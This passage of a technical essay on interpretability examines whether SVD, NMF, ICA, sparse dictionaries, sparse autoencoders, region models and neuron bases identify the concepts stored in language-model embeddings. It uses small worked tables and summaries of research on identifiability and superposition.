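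The choice of basis is least constrained when the dictionary has as many vectors as the embedding has dimensions. Any 300 linearly independent vectors can reconstruct a 300-dimensional embedding perfectly, and 300 random vectors are almost certain to be linearly independent. The four bases that Yamagiwa and colleagues compared all had zero reconstruction error, but their DistRatio scores ranged from 1.04 to 1.57.

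### Five words and two concepts

Suppose a table lists five words. One column marks whether each word names an animal, and the other marks whether it names a vehicle. "Jaguar" names both.

| Word | Animal | Vehicle | Weight on (1, 1) | Weight on (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fox | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| owl | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| van | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| tram | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| jaguar | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

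The basis vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) rebuild the table exactly, and so do their sum (1, 1) and their difference (1, −1). On the sum, jaguar scores highest and the other four words tie. The difference separates animals from vehicles, but jaguar scores zero on it, as would a word for something that is neither.

The SVD returns the sum and the difference. Without centering,

XᵀX = [3 1; 1 3],

where the semicolon separates the two rows. Its eigenvalues are 4 and 2, and the eigenvectors point along (1, 1) and (1, −1). The squared entries of the table add up to 6, so keeping only the sum direction leaves an error of 2. Keeping only the animal direction leaves an error of 3, because it loses the vehicle coordinates of van, tram and jaguar. Anyone who chose between these two directions by their error would choose the mixture. With two directions, both bases have zero error and the comparison is a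 tie.

Subtracting the mean does not help. PCA finds the same two directions in the opposite order, and the difference explains 83% of the variance, compared with 50% for the animal direction.

*When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2022) gives the conditions under which PCA recovers the true concepts: they must be uncorrelated, have unequal variances and lie along perpendicular directions. Only the last condition holds here. The animal and vehicle columns have equal variances, and their correlation is −0.67 because most words that are one are not the other.

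The SVD basis is still unique apart from signs, because 4 and 2 are different. Every run on this table gives the same two vectors, but both mix the concepts, so a repeatable basis isn't evidence that its vectors match the concepts.

### Close singular values and noise

Without jaguar, XᵀX becomes [2 0; 0 2]. Every direction accounts for the same share of the data's sum of squares, so any two perpendicular unit vectors can serve as the right singular vectors. These pairs include the pure concepts, their sum and difference (scaled to unit length), and every rotation in between. Which pair the SVD returns depends on details of the software.

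Adding a fifth word with a very small embedding breaks the tie. If the word lies at (0.01, 0.01), the only valid singular directions are the sum and difference of the animal and vehicle directions. If it lies at (0.01, 0), they are the animal and vehicle directions themselves. In both cases, this one word determines the whole basis but changes the error by at most 0.0002.

*Singular vectors under random perturbation* (2010) gives a similar example. A 2 × 2 matrix with 1 + ε and 1 − ε on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere has singular vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). Setting the diagonal entries to 1 and the others to ε changes no entry by more than ε, but it turns the singular vectors by 45 degrees, however small ε is.

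The size of the gap between singular values limits how far this can go. According to a 1970 theorem by Davis and Kahan, which *Spectral Methods for Data Science* (2020) explains, the bound on the turn grows in proportion to the noise and in inverse proportion to the gap. *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians* (2014) puts it in a form that is easy to apply. For one eigenvector of XᵀX,

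sin θ ≤ 2‖E‖ / g,

where θ is the angle of the turn, ‖E‖ is the size of the change in XᵀX, and g is the distance to the nearest other eigenvalue. For the five words g is 2, so a change of size 0.1 can turn the singular vectors by at most 6 degrees. For the four words g is zero and the theorem gives no protection.

If several singular values lie close together but far from the rest, the subspace that their vectors span is stable even though the individual vectors are not. The reconstruction error depends on the subspace, so it is also stable and does not show that the individual vectors are unstable. A token table with thousands of columns has thousands of singular values, so many are bound to be close together. The singular values of the GPT-2 attention matrices that the Conjecture researchers studied also decline slowly, so neighbouring vectors may be partly mixed, though the clear themes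 in the researchers' token lists suggest that the mixing was not complete.

A finished model's weights contain no measurement noise, and repeating the SVD on them gives the same result. The useful test is how much a singular vector would change with a different training run or, for activations, a different sample of text. A vector that would change completely in either case is weak evidence about how the model represents anything.

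### Embeddings that are themselves arbitrary

The same algebra applies when older word embeddings are trained, before anyone factorizes them. *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings* (Carrington, Bharath and Preston, 2019) points out that latent semantic analysis, word2vec and GloVe all fit a product of two matrices, one for words and one for contexts. Multiplying the word vectors by any invertible matrix and the context vectors by its inverse leaves the fit unchanged. *Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings* (2025) makes the same point about word2vec's main training method, and removes the freedom to choose that matrix by fixing in advance as many vectors as there are dimensions.

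This freedom includes stretching, which, unlike rotation, changes the angles between word vectors. By Carrington and colleagues' formula, a 300-dimensional embedding has 45,149 degrees of freedom that can change cosine similarities without changing the fit. They note that researchers already use one of these when they multiply an SVD embedding by a power of its singular values and tune the power to improve results on word tasks.

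Stretching a column changes the SVD basis. Doubling the vehicle column of the five-word table moves the first singular vector from (0.71, 0.71) to (0.21, 0.98), which points almost entirely along the vehicle axis. The stretched table fits the original text equally well, so its singular vectors partly reflect an arbitrary scale that training happened to produce. This argument does not necessarily apply to a language model's token table, because other layers also constrain those vectors.

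### What non-negativity adds

Non-negativity rules out most choices of A, because neither CA nor A⁻¹D may contain a negative entry. In the five-word table, it allows only reordering and rescaling. Fox has a vehicle coordinate of zero, so every basis vector with a positive weight in fox must also have a vehicle coordinate of zero, which makes it a multiple of (1, 0). By the same reasoning, van requires a multiple of (0, 1). With two basis vectors and zero error, NMF must therefore return the two concepts that the SVD mixed.

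The result depends on the pure examples. Consider a table with only these three words:

| Word | Coordinates | Weights on (1, 0) and (0, 1) | Weights on (2, 1) and (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| pony | (2, 1) | 2 and 1 | 1 and 0 |
| beetle | (1, 2) | 1 and 2 | 0 and 1 |
| jaguar | (1, 1) | 1 and 1 | 1/3 and 1/3 |

Both dictionaries are non-negative and fit the data exactly. So does the pair (3, 1) and (1, 3), along with infinitely many others. The reconstruction error and the non-negativity constraint therefore give no reason to prefer a basis vector for "animal" to one for "two parts animal to one part vehicle".

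Donoho and Stodden, in *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?*, explain the difference geometrically. The non-negative combinations of the basis vectors form a cone. For an exact NMF, this cone must contain every item and lie inside the region where all coordinates are non-negative. In the five-word table the items reach both edges of that region, so only one cone fits. Pony, beetle and jaguar don't reach either edge, so more than one cone fits around them.

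Requiring only the codes to be non-negative never makes the basis unique, because any cone that contains the data lies inside a wider one. Semi-NMF has this problem because it allows negative entries in the basis vectors. For the five words, it could return (1, −0.1) and (−0.1, 1) as easily as the pure concepts. A unique solution requires a further restriction, such as sparsity.

Donoho and Stodden also show that ordinary NMF has many solutions when every entry of the table is well above zero and there are as many basis vectors as columns. In that case, the cone can always be slightly narrower and still contain every item.

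### Two conditions for a unique NMF

Donoho and Stodden proved that the factorization is unique for a particular kind of image collection. Each image is a sum of non-negative parts, and each part can appear in several positions. Every part in every position must have a pixel of its own, which no other part fills. The collection must also contain every combination of positions.

They tested the theorem on 256 drawings of a swimmer with four limbs, each in one of four positions. NMF recovered all 16 combinations of limb and position. But every drawing also contained the same torso, which slightly violated the theorem's conditions, and faint copies of it appeared in several of the limb vectors. A part that is always present can be mixed into the vectors for other parts without increasing the error. NMF could distribute the large mean of word embeddings among the basis vectors in the same way.

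Later work uses a more general condition called separability. Codes are separable if, for every basis vector, at least one item uses only that vector. *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition* (2025) traces the idea to satellite imaging, where researchers assumed that for every material on the ground, some pixel showed only that material.

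Plain NMF can have more than one solution even when the codes are separable. If the true concepts in the three-word table are (2, 1) and (1, 2), then pony and beetle are pure examples of them, but (1, 0) and (0, 1) also fit the table. An algorithm that assumes separability avoids this ambiguity by finding the items at the corners of the data and using them as basis vectors. It would return pony and beetle, which is correct only if the codes are separable.

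For plain NMF, a similar condition must also hold for the dictionary. *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2022) calls separability of both factors "rather strong, and not satisfied by most data sets". The usual weaker alternative is the sufficiently scattered condition. It requires the codes to spread out enough that their cone contains every vector c with

c₁ + c₂ + … + cₖ ≥ √(k − 1) ‖c‖,

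plus a technical condition that rules out borderline cases. With two concepts this still amounts to requiring pure examples. With three it does not, and six items with the weights 3, 1 and 0 in every possible order are sufficient.

The exact NMF is unique up to order and scale if k equals the rank of the table and both the codes and the dictionary are sufficiently scattered. *Bounded Simplex-Structured Matrix Factorization* (2022) states this theorem but adds that, in practice, the two factors are unlikely to both meet the condition. The codes usually meet it because they contain many zeros, but the dictionary often does not.

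Fu and colleagues show what can go wrong without such guarantees by comparing two methods for finding five topics in 1,683 news articles. Latent Dirichlet allocation, a standard topic model with no known guarantee of identifiability, put "school", "gm", "workers", "arkansas" and "strike" near the top of one topic, mixing a strike at General Motors with a school shooting in Arkansas. The other method, which has a guarantee of identifiability under mild conditions, gave each story its own topic. The methods also differ in other ways, so the guarantee may not fully explain the better result.

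### Whether embeddings meet these conditions

Embeddings are unlikely to meet the conditions for a unique factorization because few words are pure examples of one concept. A token has a language, a spelling, a part of speech and a frequency as well as a topic. In the token table that Liu and Han examined, "king" scored high on directions for both royalty and the letter K. The sufficiently scattered condition allows some mixing, but still requires many items that lack a given concept altogether.

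The table also has negative entries, and removing them affects the zeros on which uniqueness depends. Subtracting each column's minimum typically creates only one zero per column. With 300 basis vectors in 300 dimensions, Donoho and Stodden's argument would require each column to have zeros for 299 linearly independent items. Setting negative entries to zero creates plenty of zeros, but the resulting basis describes an altered table.

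NMF is more likely to have a unique solution on data with many true zeros, such as word counts or the sparse autoencoder codes that Goodfire used as input. But these uniqueness theorems all describe exact factorizations of data that non-negative parts produced, so a small but nonzero error on a trained embedding does not confirm that such parts exist.

### Independence and the normal distribution

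ICA instead relies on the concepts being statistically independent. Leemann and colleagues restate the standard theorem for embeddings. Suppose there are as many concepts as dimensions, each with its own direction, and no direction is a linear combination of the others. If the concepts are independent and at most one is normally distributed, any transformation that makes the columns independent recovers the concepts up to order and scale. The directions need not be perpendicular, and the concepts may have equal variances.

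Adding four words that are neither animals nor vehicles, all at (0, 0), makes the five-word table a suitable case. One third of the nine words name animals, one third name vehicles, and one ninth name both, so the two concepts are independent. Because the concepts are uncorrelated and have equal variances, PCA cannot distinguish between rotations, but ICA can. The pure concepts have a kurtosis of 1.5, while their sum and difference each have a kurtosis of 2.25, which is closer to the value of 3 for a bell curve.

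Varimax fails on the same table because it picks the axes with the highest kurtosis, which are the sum and the difference. Rohe and Zeng's theorem does not cover this case, since it requires a kurtosis above 3. A yes-or-no concept meets that requirement if it applies to fewer than about 21% of the words. Most topics are much rarer than this, but a property such as "noun" may not be.

Yamagiwa and colleagues acknowledge that ICA cannot work on normally distributed embeddings, but report no sign of this problem in theirs. The assumption that concepts are independent is harder to defend. Leemann and colleagues give examples of concepts that can be correlated, such as height and weight, or the wing and head colours of birds. They also describe an image classifier that mistook a traffic light at night for a jack-o'-lantern because most of its jack-o'-lantern pictures had dark backgrounds. ICA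 could never return "animal" and "vehicle" from the original five words, because those two columns are correlated and whitened columns are not.

For correlated concepts, Leemann and colleagues propose using how images change instead of how often concepts occur together. If a small change in beak length affects different pixels from a small change in wing colour, the encoder's gradients contain traces of this, and the concepts become identifiable. Their methods matched the true concepts up to 29% better than rival methods. There is no obvious equivalent for a token table, because a token is a single vocabulary entry with no pixels to vary.

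ICA does have one clear advantage over the SVD. Whitening removes the effect of any invertible matrix except for a rotation, and ICA then chooses the rotation itself, so stretching an embedding should leave its ICA scores essentially unchanged. Yamagiwa and colleagues tested this by applying random rotations and scalings to embeddings in different languages before matching the axes. Translation accuracy fell only from 19.5% to 18.6% with ICA, but from 85.0% to 18.7% with a rotation fitted to known translation pairs. ICA's axes therefore depend little on the embedding's arbitrary coordinates, though this does not show that each axis is a concept.

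### Sparsity and the number of examples

Sparse coding selects the basis in which items need the fewest basis vectors. The five words need six nonzero weights with the pure concepts and nine with their sum and difference. No other pair of vectors brings the total below six, so sparsity picks out the concepts in this example, which reconstruction error could not do.

It fails for pony, beetle and jaguar. The pure concepts need six nonzero weights, while (2, 1) and (1, 2) need only four. Two other pairs of the words' own vectors also need four, so the lowest count does not identify a single pair. The count also depends on the size of the dictionary. Adding (1, 1) as a third atom to the five-word dictionary reduces the count from six to five, and the new atom stands only for "jaguar".

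Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, prove that a dictionary is unique under three main conditions. First, two different codes with at most s nonzero weights must never give the same vector, which requires any 2s atoms to be linearly independent (the spark condition). Second, the items must be built from varied enough combinations of atoms, with many items for each combination. Third, the recovered dictionary must not be much larger than the true one. If all three hold and the error is small, the recovered atoms differ from the true ones by at most a constant times the error.

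Low error therefore counts as evidence in this setting, but only when the other conditions also hold. Garfinkle and Hillar note that one can in principle check a finished dictionary and its codes against these conditions. There is no efficient general way to do this, because testing the spark condition alone is NP-hard.

The number of examples in the theorem is also very large. For m atoms with s active per item, it is

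N = m(s − 1) · (m choose s) + m,

where (m choose s) is the number of ways to pick s atoms from m. With 10 atoms and 3 active, 2,410 suitably chosen items are enough, while an earlier theorem in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (2011) used 43,200. With 1,000 atoms and 5 active, the newer formula gives about 33 quadrillion, and Gemma's token table has 256,000 rows.

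These numbers are sufficient, but fewer items can be enough. Cohen and Gillis (2018), in *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning*, cite results showing that roughly m log m items are enough for random codes if each item uses no more than about √m atoms. They also prove that the number of well-spread items needed grows only in proportion to the number of atoms when there are no more atoms than dimensions and a fixed share of each code is zero.

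Cohen and Gillis also show that an exact, sparse factorization need not be unique. In their example, two completely different dictionaries of three atoms each reconstruct the same nine items in three dimensions, using at most two atoms per item. Adding one more item in the right place removes the ambiguity. Such coincidences have probability zero when the items are random, but how closely the words of a language resemble random combinations of atoms is an open question.

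### Conditions for sparse autoencoders

An SAE does not search for the best sparse code, so theorems about sparse coding do not automatically apply to it. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions on how the features overlap, an SAE's best solution is unique and recovers the true features in the limit of extreme sparsity, where almost every active input contains just one feature. Outside that limit, a feature's value can shrink or vanish in the SAE's code.

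Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, look for conditions closer to practice. They first prove that fixing the dictionary is not enough, because for some dictionaries two encoders can be equally accurate and still activate different atoms. They then prove that two SAEs must have nearly the same atoms and codes if four conditions hold:

- Both have a low error on almost every input.
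- The atoms active in any two inputs, taken together, are nearly perpendicular.
- No two atoms always occur together.
- The weights vary enough from input to input.

The second condition is an approximate form of the restricted isometry property. For any code c that uses only those atoms, it requires

(1 − δ)‖c‖² ≤ ‖cD‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖c‖²,

with a small δ. If δ is less than 1, two different codes on those atoms cannot give the same vector.

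Nelson and colleagues trained several versions of an SAE repeatedly on the same activations, changing only the random seed. Every version had 4,096 atoms, and up to 40 could be active at once. For each pair of runs, they matched the atoms and measured the average cosine similarity between matches, as well as the share of atoms active in either run that were active in both.

| Activations | Version of the SAE | Reconstruction error | Similarity of atoms | Shared active atoms |
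|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | Standard | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| Pythia-160M | Negative weights allowed | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| Pythia-160M | Also penalises overlapping atoms | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| Pythia-160M | Also uses a five-step encoder | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |
| DINOv2 | Standard | 0.217 | 0.836 | 0.519 |
| DINOv2 | Negative weights allowed | 0.235 | 0.862 | 0.524 |
| DINOv2 | Also penalises overlapping atoms | 0.237 | 0.846 | 0.585 |
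| DINOv2 | Also uses a five-step encoder | 0.191 | 0.807 | 0.356 |

For both models, the version with the lowest error was the least repeatable by either measure. On artificial data from a known random dictionary, by contrast, the five-step encoder reduced the error to 0.001 and its runs agreed almost perfectly. Nelson and colleagues think the remaining obstacle on real activations is the difficulty of training. Another possibility is that real activations, unlike the artificial data, are not sums of a few atoms, in which case there may be no single dictionary to find.

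## Do concepts lie along single basis vectors?

Supporters of all four criteria hope that each basis vector will stand for one concept, which presupposes the linear representation hypothesis. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) splits this hypothesis into two claims: every concept lies along a single line, and every activation is a sum of a few such concepts. If a model stores more concepts than its space has dimensions, or if a concept fills a plane or a region, an SVD or NMF basis can have zero reconstruction error without having a separate vector for each concept.

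### More concepts than dimensions

According to the superposition hypothesis, a model stores many concepts along directions that are nearly, but not exactly, perpendicular. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks can learn to do this. Each input x was a list of features, most of them zero, and the network had to compress it into a shorter vector h and then rebuild it:

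h = Wx and x̂ = max(0, Wᵀh + b).

Each column of W is the direction of one feature. Without the max step, the network kept only the most important features, one per dimension, much as PCA would. With the max step and features that were rare enough, it stored more features than h had dimensions.

The best arrangement for three equally important and equally rare features in two dimensions is an equilateral triangle. If the features are fruit, tools and cities, their directions can be (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). When an input contains only fruit, h is (1, 0), and its dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. With b at zero, the max step replaces the negatives with zero, so the network recovers the input exactly. When fruit and tools occur together, h is (0.5, 0.87) and the network recovers only half of each. Features occur together less often when they are rarer,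 so this error is less frequent.

A table of ten fruits, ten tools and ten cities at these three points has a mean of zero, so its SVD and PCA agree. Every direction explains exactly half of the variance, and any two perpendicular directions rebuild the data exactly. The concept directions are not perpendicular, so at most one of them can be a singular vector. The table below shows the codes when one of them is, and the codes for a dictionary that contains the fruit and tool directions.

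| Words | Embedding | Weights on (1, 0) and (0, 1) | Weights on the fruit and tool directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| fruits | (1, 0) | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| tools | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5 and 0.87 | 0 and 1 |
| cities | (−0.5, −0.87) | −0.5 and −0.87 | −1 and −1 |

The first singular vector separates fruit from a mixture of tools and cities, and the second separates tools from cities. If the groups differ in size, the SVD has a unique solution, but its singular vectors still don't line up with the concepts. With 10 fruits, 20 tools and 30 cities, for example, each singular vector of the uncentered table lies 15 degrees from the nearest concept.

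The limit on ICA applies to any dictionary of at most d vectors, even if they are not perpendicular. Such a dictionary can represent further concepts only by combining those vectors, if at all. For example, the dictionary in the last column has zero error, and its two vectors match the concepts "fruit" and "tool" exactly, but it represents a city as minus one fruit and minus one tool.

NMF has the same limit. Subtracting the column minimums moves the fruits to (1.5, 0.87), the tools to (0, 1.73) and the cities to (0, 0). One vector for fruit and one for tools then rebuild the shifted table exactly, with cities given zero weight on both. Semi-NMF needs three vectors to reach zero error here, because non-negative sums of two vectors cannot point in all three directions. It can then give each concept its own vector, but zero error does not require this.

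In the networks of Elhage and colleagues, pairs of independent features pointed in exactly opposite directions over a wide range of settings. If language models do the same, a singular vector with unrelated topics at its two ends could accurately reflect how the model stores them. But Elhage and colleagues chose the features themselves and said it was very unclear what would generalise to real networks.

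A dictionary can also leave out a concept even when it has room for more vectors. Suppose "cat", "dog" and "cow" have three perpendicular directions. Cat and dog score 1 on the sum of the cat and dog directions, and cow scores 0, so a later layer can read off "pet" perfectly. But the three animal vectors already reconstruct every item, so adding a vector for "pet" would not reduce the error.

### Concepts that need several dimensions

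Engels and colleagues question whether every concept lies on a line. They call a feature with several dimensions reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two parts that are statistically independent, or that never occur together. A city's latitude and longitude might be an example of the first kind, and dog breeds an example of the second. A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift can split it in either way.

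Researchers looked for irreducible features by grouping the atoms of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) by cosine similarity, rebuilding activations from one group at a time and applying PCA to the result. In GPT-2, one group showed the days of the week in order around a circle, and others showed the months and the years of the twentieth century. Days and months also formed circles in Mistral 7B. For GPT-2's days, the rotation that minimized mutual information between the two coordinates still left 0.95 bits, whereas independent coordinates would have none.

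Engels and colleagues also changed the circles inside Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B while the models did arithmetic with days and months, and found evidence that the models use the circles for these calculations. This is stronger evidence than a circle in a plot, which could arise just because neighbouring days occur in similar texts.

An idealised circle shows what the SVD would do with such a concept. Place the seven days at equal distances around a circle, with Monday at (1, 0). The two singular values are equal, so any pair of perpendicular axes will do. On the axis through Monday, the scores are:

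| Days | Score |
|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 |
| Tuesday and Sunday | 0.62 |
| Wednesday and Saturday | −0.22 |
| Thursday and Friday | −0.90 |

This axis might be called "around the start of the week", but an axis through Thursday would have been just as valid. Only the plane as a whole has an obvious name. ICA cannot use kurtosis to choose between the axes, because every axis in the plane has a kurtosis of 1.5. A sparse dictionary could give each day its own easily named atom, but someone would have to compare the atoms' directions to discover the order of the week, which is roughly what Engels and colleagues did.

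Fel, Kowal and Byun at Goodfire build the grouping into the method instead. *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* describes networks that resemble SAEs but switch whole blocks of basis vectors on and off together. In the simplest version, an encoder computes a weight for every basis vector, and the network keeps only the blocks with the longest weight vectors. The weights within a block can take any values, so each block represents a subspace, and people name the subspace rather than its individual axes. Rotating the axes within a block changes neither the reconstruction error nor which blocks are active.

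One block in the image model DINOv3 responded to arches, and position within the block changed smoothly from the bottom of an arch to the top. Researchers had long known that InceptionV1, an older image model, has neurons that each detect curves at a particular angle. A single block in that model covered all the angles continuously, while each neuron or SAE atom covered only part of the range.

Fel and colleagues then measured how many dimensions the blocks used by calculating their stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values of a block's activity divided by the largest squared value. A line has a stable rank of 1 and an evenly filled circle has 2. Each block had 16 vectors, but the average stable rank across 32,000 concepts in DINOv3 was between two and four. Fel and colleagues conclude that most concepts in vision models are multidimensional. The method may favour this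 result, because once a block is active, using a second or third dimension reduces the error without reducing sparsity. They also point out that images are projections of a three-dimensional world, so the figure may not apply to words.

### Clusters and regions

A concept might also be a region of the space where its members lie close together, rather than a direction. The simplest method based on this idea is k-means clustering, which represents each item by one basis vector, the centre of its cluster.

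In an informal experiment, a researcher compared k-means with SAEs on activations from two layers of Pythia-70M, using about 4,000 or 16,000 clusters to match the number of atoms in the SAEs. K-means explained 72 to 87% of the variance. Basic SAEs explained about as much, and better ones, which use many atoms per activation, often explained more than 90%. On GPT-2, another researcher explained about 87% of the variance with 3,072 clusters and 95% with an SAE using 32 active atoms. On a quick look, the clusters also seemed to group related words and contexts.

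K-means comes fairly close to SAEs in reconstructing activations, without assuming that activations are sums of concepts. This weakens a common argument for SAEs, that they could not reconstruct activations so well unless activations were sums of a few concepts. The k-means result is not evidence for clusters either. K-means also explained 70 to 85% of the variance in a preliminary run on random data, although the researcher had not checked the code. The first version of the main comparison reported up to 90% for k-means because it calculated explained variance differently from the SAE results.

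A more developed method describes each activation by its region and its position within that region. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, include the three researchers who had earlier applied semi-NMF to neuron activations. They fitted between 1,000 and 32,000 regions to 100 million activations from Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, using a mixture of factor analyzers. An activation in region k has the form

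x = μₖ + Wₖz + noise,

where μₖ is the centre of the region, the ten columns of Wₖ are its local directions, and z says how far x lies along each.

One region in Llama centred on the word "National". Moving an activation towards its centre made the model more likely to produce words such as "Association", "Institute" and "Museum". One local direction promoted sports words such as "League" and "Hockey", and another promoted "Committee" and "Congress". These directions apply only around that centre, whereas a singular vector applies across the entire vocabulary. The local directions are still not a unique basis, because rotating the columns of Wₖ leaves the model of the region unchanged.

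Some concepts covered several regions. Of 670 regions, 61% had at least one region on the same theme among their three nearest neighbours, and for 20% all three neighbours shared the theme. In one such neighbourhood, regions for happiness, surprise and other feelings formed a wider region for emotions.

Shafran and colleagues report that interpretable parts made up 96% of the total length of the vectors in their decompositions, compared with 29% for SAEs, but the two figures come from different tests. They counted a region's local part as interpretable if an activation's nearest neighbours shared a concept that distant points lacked, whereas an SAE atom counted only if its published description fitted the text. Their method also splits an activation into just two main parts, which are easier to name than dozens.

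A benchmark that tests interventions gives a fairer comparison. For each method, a learned mask selects the components that seem to carry a property, such as a city's continent. Changing those components should change the model's answer to match. The last column below shows results for a method that learns its own directions from labelled examples.

| Model | Property | PCA (%) | SAE (%) | Regions (%) | Learned from labels (%) |
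|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Position of an answer | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 92.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 69.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 64.1 |
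| Llama-3.1-8B | Position of an answer | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 91.7 |

Regions beat PCA and SAEs on all the geographical properties. For these, the centres alone did almost as well in Gemma as the full method. But for the position of an answer in a multiple-choice question, using only the centres reduced Gemma's score from 80% to 39%. So some properties depend on which region an activation is in, and others on a direction within the region. PCA and SAEs scored about the same on the geographical properties, which is surprisingly good for PCA if superposition is common.

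### Neurons and embedding coordinates

In late 2026, several researchers argued that the individual neurons in models' MLP layers are already interpretable units. In October, Cammarata estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so each neuron has two. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

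The new estimate depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself". Cammarata treats this as one job that grew, but someone who saw only the finished neuron could reasonably count two. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the exact percentage varies with the threshold for weak activations.

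*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study, tested a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Given a written description of a neuron, another model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply, repeated the zeroing test on 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Explaining a single prediction may therefore involve more neurons as models grow, even if each neuron is interpretable.

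Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, judged neurons by what they add to the output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" for two unrelated inputs, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This figure and Cammarata's 90% measure different things. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* points out that a unit can pass one test for having a single meaning, such as playing one causal role, and fail another, such as responding to a coherent set of inputs.

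The evidence on neurons is mixed. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, an older image classifier, principal components gave more complete and more understandable explanations than neurons. Even if the favourable results hold for language models, they would be weak evidence about the columns of an embedding table, because a neuron has a special status that an embedding coordinate lacks.

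Neuron axes are special because the model applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately. For example, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero turns the vector (3, −1) into (3, 0). If we first rotate the vector 45 degrees anticlockwise, it becomes (2.83, 1.41), which the function leaves unchanged, and rotating it back gives (3, −1). Rotating the axes therefore changes what the network computes, so training can favour aligning useful quantities with individual neurons. Elhage and colleagues call such axes a privileged basis, and add that it makes alignment with concepts possible but does not guarantee it.

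An embedding does not pass through such a function before the next set of weights, so those weights can undo any invertible change to its coordinates. In many language models, a normalisation step limits these changes to rotations, but rotations are enough to make the individual coordinates arbitrary. This is consistent with the word intrusion test, where the original GloVe coordinates scored near chance.

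Separately trained models end up with different coordinates. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compared nine separately trained copies of Pythia-70M and found that their internal vectors differed by what looked like a random rotation. An SAE trained on one copy reconstructed another's activations worse than predicting their mean would. With a single rotation fitted to one batch of activations, its explained variance came within 0.025 of what an SAE achieved on the copy it was trained on. The directions were arranged similarly in each copy, but a given coordinate had no shared meaning.

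Rotating an embedding affects SVD and NMF differently. The singular vectors rotate with the embedding, so every item keeps the same scores. The same is true of ICA and basic semi-NMF. Ordinary NMF depends on the coordinates because negative numbers must be removed first. In the earlier table of cat, dog, car and bus, replacing negative numbers with zero leaves car at (0, 1) and bus at (0, 0). If we first rotate the embedding 45 degrees anticlockwise, both vehicles end up at (0, 0), and NMF can no longer distinguish them. NMF could therefore find different parts in two copies of a model that differ only by a rotation.

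In practice, embedding coordinates are not completely arbitrary. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) found in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* that some coordinates of the residual stream stand out. They tentatively attributed this to Adam, the usual training algorithm, which scales its steps separately for each parameter. *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* explains the reasoning with a thought experiment in which a network's parameters are rotated before training and rotated back afterwards. Plain gradient descent gives the same model as it would without the rotation, but Adam gives a different one. However, the training algorithm can make a coordinate unusual without giving it a meaning.

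Superposition may also affect embeddings more than neurons. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in the residual stream, where the need for it is much greater. She does not expect it among neurons, where interference would cause too much noise. If so, neurons could be individually interpretable even if the token embedding table held more concepts than it has columns.

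Neurons might help to interpret embeddings in another way. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) explains that a neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream. That vector has as many entries as a token embedding, and a layer usually has several times as many neurons as the embedding has dimensions. The fixed vectors therefore form an overcomplete dictionary that comes with the model, and they were not trained to minimise reconstruction error.

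## Is low error with few active components better evidence?

Supporters of sparse dictionaries argue that when each item may use only a few atoms, its code can compensate much less for badly chosen ones. A wrong dictionary should then reconstruct badly, so low error would be a sign that the atoms match the true features.

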